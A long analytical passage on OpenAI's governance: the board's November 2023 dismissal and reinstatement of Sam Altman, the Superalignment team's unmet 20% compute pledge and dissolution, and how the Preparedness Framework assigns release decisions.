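Whether Altman meant to deceive matters less to an overseer than it did in court. A director who wrongly believes that the DSB approved a feature will make the same decision whether the person who said so lied or misread an email. Intent matters more for choosing a remedy. If the problem was honest miscommunication, OpenAI could have fixed much of it by sending the DSB's written decisions straight to the directors. If Altman was deceiving them, they would also have needed a way to learn about models that never reached the DSB.

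When Toner repeated her criticisms in 2024, Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, also cited an independent review of Altman's dismissal. According to Silicon UK, the review found that the earlier directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security. Some of the testimony is consistent with that finding. Murati described her own criticism of Altman as entirely about management. Campbell thought the model in India posed little danger, and the DSB probably did review GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody in these accounts points to a dangerous model that reached the public because Altman misinformed someone.

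The former directors complained that they could not have known if one had. A boss who can no longer rely on a subordinate's proposals has to investigate them, refuse them all or replace the subordinate. Toner said that all four directors who dismissed Altman had concluded that they "couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". They had little capacity to investigate and could hardly refuse everything the company did, so in November 2023 they used their one strong power and voted to replace him.

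## The power to dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on a Friday, within their legal rights, and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday.

### The five days

Field reported that on Thursday, November 16, 2023, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board, which he chaired. A majority of the six-member board required four votes, so the three directors from outside the company needed Sutskever's.

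Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg. Toner testified that the decision began when he brought them to her. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

The directors may also have felt that time was short. In October Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and had at one point supported the idea. If she had left, the three directors who worked at OpenAI would have outnumbered the two who did not.

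On Friday, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, takes this account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed about 260 people for it.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which hindered its work. It gave no examples. Microsoft found out minutes before the public did, according to Foley & Lardner. Brockman quit in protest.

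At a staff meeting after the announcement, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript cited by The Information. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", The Mendocino Voice reported. Altman says he meant to accept the dismissal until others fought back. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, noted that a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gives a different account.

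According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes at one meeting to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said that the executive team would otherwise quit. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think these were such circumstances.

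On Sunday the board said that it stood by its decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati seems to have refused to sign this statement, judging by a text she sent to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. That night the board chose Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive.

Murati, whom the board had picked to replace Altman, was by then trying to use the job to bring him back. According to Field, the two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Murati told Altman that the directors were convinced he had to go and that things looked "directionally very bad". Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes.

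Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees then sent the board an open letter demanding Altman's reinstatement and the directors' resignation, and threatening to move to a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would lead. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Field puts the number at more than 750, which would be about 97% of the staff. Murati's signature came first. Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

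On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. The new board would oversee an independent review of the events. Altman got his job back immediately but did not return to the board until the following March.

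### What the board did not control

Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this its own kind of governance failure. A lawyer raised the remark at the 2026 trial. According to California Insider, Altman clarified in answer to OpenAI's lawyer that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board.

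He was right about the law, since the directors kept their rights throughout those five days. Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were three of the four remaining directors and could have refused to give way, but other people controlled what OpenAI needed to keep operating.

The first group was the staff, many of whom had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees had few other chances to sell. Altman's dismissal interrupted the sale, and his return revived it within days. Foley & Lardner found it understandable that employees would oppose anything that disrupted the sale, and thought Altman's power was at its peak at that time.

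Some signers gave reasons other than money. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his stake and that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati gave a similar reason, saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times. Rosie Campbell, the safety employee who later testified about the model in India, signed because she feared that the staff would end up at Microsoft. The letter threatened that move, but she hoped that nobody would have to make it.

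Employees also faced social pressure to sign. Hundreds of them were posting hearts and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online, and in a company of 770 a missing signature would have been easy to notice. The letter is therefore a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman, or even of how many would have left. But the directors still faced a serious threat, because if only half of 700 signers had meant it, OpenAI would have lost about 350 people, or 45% of its staff.

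Investors, led by Microsoft, also pushed for Altman's reinstatement and a new board, according to Fortune (2023). They had no votes, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to quit believable. Employees who left could expect to keep their colleagues and their boss instead of having to look for work separately.

Nadella testified that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". He feared they would leave en masse and thought this would be very bad for both companies, according to California Insider. His account is plausible, because on Monday morning Murati asked him to show public support for the team. She feared losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and Musk. Even if Nadella's offer was meant to keep researchers away from competitors, it would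 have weakened the board just as much as an offer meant to defeat it.

Toner testified that Microsoft was a critical but indirect player. Zilis, who was no longer a director by then, recalled Nadella saying of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and took this to mean complete control, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Her interpretation deserves some caution given her ties to Musk, and complete control seems too strong, since Microsoft did not choose when Altman was dismissed and could not stop it.

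Microsoft had a say in who would replace the directors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned. The Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them, and one of the 14 later joined, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella called these suggestions, and formally they were, since Microsoft had no right to appoint or reject a director. But a suggestion from a company's largest investor can work like a veto when the company needs that investor's money and computers.

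### Haste, silence and no committed successor

The directors weakened their position by not preparing the people whose cooperation they needed, never properly explaining their decision, and choosing a successor who did not support it.

Sutskever said the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". Foley & Lardner made the same criticism. The firm thought any consultation with outside advisers must have been cursory, and that lawyers and public relations specialists could have helped the directors think through how staff and investors would respond. It also criticised the timing of the announcement. Companies often release bad news on a Friday to limit attention, but this was a quiet Friday before a holiday week, and OpenAI became the main story.

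The directors acted in haste partly to preserve secrecy. They were keeping Sutskever's memo and their discussions from Altman, and warning Microsoft, consulting senior staff or asking Altman for his side would have raised the risk of a leak. They chose surprise, so nobody outside the group of four was ready to defend the decision when it became public.

The directors then said very little about their reasons. Nadella testified that he could not get a straight answer from them. In 2026 Toner, McCauley and Sutskever described specific complaints under oath, including false statements about safety reviews, but in November 2023 the employees had only one sentence about candour. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to pressure her into reversing her decision, so the directors may have feared legal trouble. They may also have wanted to protect Murati, Sutskever's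 main source.

The board's most damaging mistake was misjudging Murati's position. She had criticised Altman for more than a year. In a document dated September 30, 2022, apparently shared with Altman, she complained of "constant panic" around projects and of pressure to do everything and do it fast. The directors seem to have assumed that she would therefore support his dismissal. She wanted Altman to manage better, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification.

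Toner gave the other side in her deposition. She said Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and did not realise that her own support would legitimise it. Toner called her "remarkably passive" and said she seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal.

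Both women have reason to defend themselves, but their accounts mostly agree. The board was counting on Murati to convince the staff, but she was still waiting for the directors to convince her. They could have learned this on Thursday by asking whether she would publicly support the dismissal and tell employees what she had told Sutskever. If she had refused, they could have looked for another successor or delayed the dismissal.

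### Whether this was a conflict about safety

After Altman returned, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. WilmerHale started on December 8, 2023, interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on March 8, 2024, but never published a full report.

WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they and he no longer trusted each other, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the board had broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, and had not expected the decision to destabilise the company.

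The new board cited the review when it expressed full confidence in Altman. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require dismissal, but this does not show that dismissing him was wrong, because boards regularly replace chief executives whom they are not obliged to replace. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons, which means the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he was not candid. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right about him.

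Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a dismissal. Zilis testified that the lack of explanation bothered her more than anything else about the episode. The committee that commissioned the review also belonged to a board formed under the agreement that brought Altman back. The findings could still be true, but outsiders cannot check them against the interviews or the documents.

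Other evidence supports WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". No director has claimed that the board dismissed Altman to stop a particular model.

There is some evidence on the other side. The Information reported at the time that employees had been arguing before the dismissal about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Some suspected that Sutskever thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly. This does not establish why the four directors voted as they did. Murati's texts bear more directly on the decision. On the Sunday night she told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and just did not want his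 "hand on agi". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the better-than-human AI that OpenAI was founded to build. If she reported their views accurately, the directors were thinking about who should control a much more powerful future technology.

That fits what Toner and McCauley have said since. Toner testified that the board's lack of information led her to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". McCauley doubted that the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight of the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". They argue that a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety, even if no current product is dangerous.

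This argument is sound, and WilmerHale's findings do not contradict it. The habits that Murati called bad management, such as telling different people different things, would also have made the company harder to oversee.

The November 2023 dispute was therefore about the conditions for overseeing safety, and nobody was trying to block a release. It still tested the board's authority, because both sides had a great deal to lose. It is harder to say how the board would have fared in a dispute over a dangerous model. Evidence of a specific danger might have won over more of the staff. But staff might also have disagreed about the evidence, in which case the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have mattered just as much.

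### A weak structure or a badly used power

People who blame the structure think any board in this position would have lost, because the staff and investors supported Altman. Those who blame the directors think the board had real power and wasted it. A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to separate the two explanations.

Suppose a director values a working OpenAI under a new chief executive at 100, Altman's return under a new board at 40, and the staff's move to Microsoft at 0. Let q be the probability that enough employees stay to keep OpenAI working if the board refuses to reinstate Altman. Refusing then has an expected value of 100q, and reinstating him has a value of 40, so the director should refuse only if q is above 0.4.

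If Microsoft had made no offer, employees who quit would have scattered among several companies, and the work would have slowed down. If the director values that outcome at 30, refusing is worth 100q + 30(1 − q), which beats giving way as long as q is above about 0.14. Microsoft's offer thus hurt the board by making employees more likely to leave and by making their leaving worse for the mission, because they would have continued the same work in a company with no charitable board above it.

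Toner's remark about the company's destruction has the same difficulty. A director who would rather see OpenAI fail than see Altman return has no reason to give way, and a board known to think like this would be hard to threaten. By Monday, though, the directors could expect a staff walkout to move the work to Microsoft rather than end it.

Better preparation would have raised q. A clear explanation on Friday, a successor who supported the decision and a promise that the share sale would go ahead might each have kept some people from signing. The directors could also have waited until the sale was complete. According to Murati's texts, they were still refusing to back down at about 2:30 on Monday morning, but by Tuesday, after the letter and after Sutskever had changed sides, they had given in. This suggests that they were responding to the size of the revolt, which grew over a weekend when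 they told the staff almost nothing.

Even a full explanation might not have stopped employees from signing the letter. Sutskever wrote the case against Altman, and Murati supplied much of the evidence for it. They knew more about his conduct than almost anyone else, yet both signed because they thought the company would collapse without him, not because they believed he had been honest. An employee who read all 52 pages of the memo could have come to the same conclusion.

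But a collapse seemed more likely the more employees were expected to leave. If most had looked likely to stay, Sutskever and Murati would have had much less reason to sign. So the first two days, when the board was least prepared, probably mattered a lot.

Many of the people who blamed the board's process had also helped to overturn its decision, which the directors had the right to make. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city", Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and the employees complained about the process in their letter. It was more comfortable for them to say that the directors had decided badly than that the directors should not have had the power. Sutskever's criticism carries more weight because he was criticising himself.

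Neither explanation is enough alone. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but its power depended on the staff's willingness to keep working afterward. A better-prepared board would have had a better chance of making the dismissal last, though probably still less than 50% while the share sale was pending and Microsoft was ready to hire everybody. Future directors can avoid the mistakes in preparation, but they cannot stop employees from leaving, and they would have little left to govern if an AI company lost most of its researchers.

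The directors won some concessions in exchange for giving way. Over the weekend, D'Angelo had been trying to get the board to accept an arrangement that Altman and Nadella rejected, so the two sides were bargaining over who would sit on the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and there was an independent review. Most of these concessions were temporary, but a board with no power would not have won them.

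### The board after the crisis

When OpenAI published WilmerHale's findings in March 2024, it also announced that Altman would rejoin the board. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart and later became an executive at OpenAI. The board adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

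The new directors had far more experience of running and overseeing large organisations than the old board. Campbell testified that she was concerned they did not have the same kind of safety experience as the directors they replaced. Such a board would probably handle a dismissal more competently, but it may also be less likely to attempt one, or to recognise a safety problem that calls for it.

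The nonprofit board has since grown to 11 people, nine of whom also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published in October 2026. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. OpenAI had promised California's attorney general that it would add a director who sat only on the nonprofit's board.

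The nonprofit can still replace the directors of the business, and through them its chief executive. But in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal, because the new directors were pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors.

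## Control over resources: the Superalignment team's computing power and its dissolution

OpenAI's directors gave way in November 2023 largely because the staff and Microsoft controlled what the company needed to operate. The Superalignment team also depended on resources it didn't control. OpenAI had publicly promised a large share of its computing power to the team's work, but executives decided how much the team got.

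### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. *Alignment* means making AI systems follow human intentions, and *superintelligence* means AI much more capable than any person. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the company had no way to control it. OpenAI gave Sutskever, Leike and their team until mid-2027 to solve the main technical problems.

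The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, check that people could trust it, and then use vast amounts of compute to set it to work on aligning superintelligence. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview published three weeks after the announcement, Leike said the team had about 20 people and would probably never have more than 100, because AI systems would eventually do nearly all the work. He described the strategy as turning compute into alignment. Without enough compute, the team could not have carried out its main idea, whereas a testing team short of chips would just run fewer tests.

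OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Leike explained that this meant 20% of the compute the company could already use plus what it had ordered. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment so far, and possibly larger than all the others combined. He wanted a number big enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but he said a much larger share could have led people to ask whether the company could still train leading models.

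OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not strictly to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It gave no figure for the compute it had secured, so nobody outside the company could work out how much 20% was.

### How much 20% could mean

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune in May 2024, draws on accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. One of them said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

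An example with invented figures shows how much these readings differ. Suppose that all the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and that the company's capacity then doubled every year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
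| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| *OpenAI's whole capacity* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | *1,500* |

If OpenAI spread the 20 units evenly, alignment research would get 5% of the company's capacity in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI could keep its promise as worded while alignment research shrank to a tiny share of its computing. The most generous reading of the promise gives 15 times as much total compute as the least generous.

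OpenAI's pledge covered only compute "secured to date", which left out later purchases, but it was easy to misread. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had not yet bought. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as OpenAI acquired more compute, Leike said it depended on how things went. He was optimistic that the team could get more if it needed more and had a good way to use it.

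A slow start was also defensible because the total included computers still on order. If 60 of the 100 units had not yet arrived in July 2023, 20 units would have been half of what OpenAI could use then. Few companies would give half their working computers to a new team of 20 people, so OpenAI could reasonably have waited for the deliveries. It would then have needed a schedule, but Kahn's source did not know of one.

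### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

The team got its compute from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra time on the specialised chips for new projects. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests, even though its total budget never came close to 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions.

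By her own account, Murati also made sure that GPT-4 Turbo went through its safety review. The two actions may be consistent. A chief technology officer has to divide a limited supply of chips among many teams, and can easily postpone research on a problem that is years away when the next model needs training now.

The team was at a disadvantage in this competition because its work brought in little money. OpenAI previously had a larger alignment group, which also worked on making current models follow instructions. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT's success, this practical work moved to other teams and grew into a project for probably more than 100 people. It improved the products, so the company had a commercial reason to pay for it. The Superalignment team kept the research on what Leike called "a problem that we don't have yet".

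A refused flex request also attracts much less attention than an overruled safety objection. The executives could turn down requests one at a time without overriding a veto or publishing a decision. They lost little trust with each refusal because few people outside the team would have heard of it.

Some refusals may have been justified. The team had only about 25 people at the end, and 20% of the compute would have been a lot for them to use well. Leike had admitted in 2023 that they still had to work out how to use it wisely and might need much less. Kahn did not report how often other teams' requests failed, so it is hard to tell whether the executives treated this team worse than others or were short of chips for everyone. But a team needs a guaranteed share most when chips are short. If the company overrides the guarantee whenever other teams want the chips, the team is no better off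 than without one.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

### Whether OpenAI broke the promise

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had promised 20% every year, it broke the promise almost immediately. If it had promised 20% spread evenly over four years, a team that received 5% in the first year would have been on schedule. Kahn gave no figure for what the team received, so his reporting does not show whether OpenAI broke its promise or was on schedule. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, nobody could have shown a breach before 2027.

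Leike had also explained more simply what the pledge meant for the team, saying, "Yes, there will be compute to do this." By that standard, OpenAI broke its promise if the sources were right that the team requested compute its projects needed and was refused.

The sources were anonymous and told Fortune that they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People close to a team that has just lost its funding and its leaders may exaggerate. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment. But Leike, who had seen the budgets himself, made a similar complaint under his own name. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His complaint is milder than theirs but supports their main point.

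The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said that access got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. One disputed this, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning, before Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. The first account would mean that the team lost compute because it lost an ally, and the second that even a co-founder with a board seat could not get OpenAI to deliver. It seems most likely that supply was poor at first and then got worse, which would make the accounts compatible. Under both accounts, the team did not get the compute OpenAI had promised in July.

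### The loss of Sutskever

Until the crisis, Sutskever could argue for the team as a co-founder, chief scientist and board member. He never came back to work after Altman's return, although he did not formally leave OpenAI until the following May. According to some reports, he led the team remotely during those months, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and did not direct it. They thought he had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute.

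Leike ran the team without Sutskever for about six months. He was a respected researcher, but he had not co-founded the company and did not sit on its board. A team whose budget depends on one person's influence can lose that budget for reasons unrelated to its research. After November 2023, the Superalignment team could lose its budget because its advocate had fallen out with the chief executive, even if nobody had decided that alignment mattered less.

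Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher, told Bloomberg in June 2024 that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources for it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, had not (Fortune, 2024). Hinton did not work at OpenAI, so his remark is weaker evidence than the accounts of people who knew the team's work. He also did not mention the other executives who took part in the refusals.

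### The departures and the end of the team

Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024 that he was leaving. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders. But three days later, Leike explained his own resignation by saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

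News that OpenAI had dissolved the team came out the same day. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company told the remaining members it was moving them to other jobs and described the change as merging them into its wider research arm. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe. Kahn did not report any mention of compute in their reply.

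In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib took the dissolution as proof that the company's attitude to safety had changed. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, were trying to stay relevant. He rejected this because they could easily have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable. He allowed that OpenAI's leaders might sincerely have come to think the danger was smaller, but argued that it was still irresponsible to close a team ten months after calling its subject a possible threat to human existence.

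Salib's last point is his strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. His reading of the departures is weaker. He argued that researchers who believed in the danger would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its support for safety work. That fits what Leike wrote, but Sutskever gave another reason in his October 2025 deposition. He said he left because he "had a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. His position at OpenAI had also been nearly impossible since November 2023, regardless of what happened to the team's compute.

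More people followed. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that by August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo had himself resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders. If his estimate is roughly right, the company lost significant trust. But that loss came late, and leaders who cared more about the next product than about this research could accept it.

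### A promise without a measure, an owner or an enforcer

OpenAI could have made the promise much harder to evade. In the example above, it could have set the amount at 1.25 units a quarter, made one executive responsible for delivering it, and carried any shortfall into the next quarter. If the team had then received 0.5 units in its first quarter, the board would have seen a shortfall of 0.75 units. The executives could still have refused to make it up, but they would have had to explain why.

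Without an agreed amount, the team could complain that it was short of compute but could not show by how much. No executive had the job of delivering the 20%. McGrew and Murati had to satisfy the whole company, and any chips they gave to Superalignment were unavailable to other teams. No one outside the company could enforce the promise either, and the researchers could not sue over it, because OpenAI had made it in a blog post and not in a contract. The nonprofit's board could have ordered the executives to deliver the compute, but after November 2023 the team no longer had a member on the board.

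Five members of the US Senate (2024) began their questions in a letter to OpenAI by asking whether the company planned to honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". This wording was broader than OpenAI's original promise, which concerned the alignment of superintelligence, and so made it easier for the company to answer yes.

OpenAI answered yes, and said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. On August 1, 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. He introduced this with "as we said last july".

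OpenAI is partly right about its July 2023 announcement, in which it said it expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence. But it described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate from the new team's work and additional to it. Altman's version lets the company count both. It also drops the words "secured to date", so if OpenAI took it literally, the amount would grow with the company. The new promise is larger in quantity but much easier to meet, since a company with popular products has to spend some compute on making them safe anyway.

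### Testimony and company statements since 2025

Sworn testimony has confirmed parts of this story but not the central claim about compute, because it does not show how much the team received. Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The same report dates the team's end to shortly after he left, which matches the 2024 accounts. In his 2023 memo to the directors, he had accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

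Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, testified that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without the kind of work its safety teams did. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would close both Superalignment and her own team, which studied readiness for very powerful AI. That date is probably wrong for Superalignment, since several news organisations reported its closure in May 2024. Either Campbell or the reporter may have conflated the two closures.

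OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell about compute only to establish that AI development needs enormous amounts of it. She agreed that commercial products needed that much, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike would presumably have disagreed, since his whole plan depended on large amounts of compute.

The trial was unlikely to answer the question about the team's computing power, since the judge had told the lawyers that the case was not about AI safety. Musk said after the verdict that he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but appeal courts rarely hear new witnesses. OpenAI's budget records for 2023 and 2024 would answer the question, and the company could publish the relevant figures without a court order.

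The 20% figure came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This monitoring watches what present AI systems do, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on controlling future ones. Under Altman's 2024 wording, however, both would count. If the increase applied to everything OpenAI ran, 100 units of ordinary work would need 20 more for monitoring, which is about 17% of the total of 120. OpenAI could then come close to 20% for safety without using any compute on the problem it had assigned to the Superalignment team.

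## Time to test before release: GPT-4o and later models

OpenAI's executives decided how much compute the Superalignment team received. They also set the release date for each new model, which limits how long staff can test it beforehand. Testers can still report a danger they find after the launch, but by then people are using the model.

On May 13, 2024, the day before Sutskever announced his departure, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text. The release was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted five months earlier as its policy for testing models and deciding whether to release them.

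### Who could say no in December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without help. OpenAI would rate every model low, medium, high or critical in each category. For example, a model that enabled anyone who had taken an introductory biology course to make a biological weapon would rate high.

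The Preparedness team ran the tests. It was supposed to test a model without safeguards, including versions trained for misuse, and then again with safeguards. The team could warn that a model was dangerous but had no power to stop its release.

The test results went to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company. The group assessed the evidence, and its chair sent the case to leadership with a draft of possible next steps. The group could advise against a release but could not block one. The chief executive or a designee made the decision. The board also received the documents and could reverse the decision or order a different course.

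One rule limited the chief executive by allowing OpenAI to release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. This gave the testers something close to a veto, because a high rating was supposed to block the release whatever the leaders wanted. But leadership also made the final decision on the rating. In an example in the document, the group's chair accepts the evidence for a high rating, which then needs leadership's agreement.

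The group could not delay a decision by taking longer over its review. In many organisations, a decision has to wait until the reviewers finish, but OpenAI allowed its leadership to decide without the group, which it said had no ability to "filibuster".

### The rules since April 2025

OpenAI replaced this version on April 15, 2025. It was still using the new version in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

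| Step | December 2023 | Since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Preparedness team tests and can warn, but cannot refuse | Automated tests for every covered model; the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper ones |
| Risk rating | The group assesses the evidence; leadership has the final say | The group judges whether the model has crossed a "high" or "critical" threshold |
| Advice | The group proposes next steps but cannot refuse | The group recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards, but cannot refuse |
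| Decision | Chief executive or delegate can refuse, and must refuse above "medium" | Chief executive or delegate can refuse, or accept the remaining risk |
| Reversal | Board can reverse | Board can reverse |

The chief executive and the board are still the only ones who can block a release. The limit on the chief executive is now vaguer. OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings, and a model with high capabilities now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards meet this standard. If it decides they don't, the chief executive can accept what OpenAI calls the residual risk.

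In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he pointed out that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This matters most when time is short, because two people can disagree about whether a week of test results shows that a risk is sufficiently small, and the framework has no numerical threshold to settle the disagreement.

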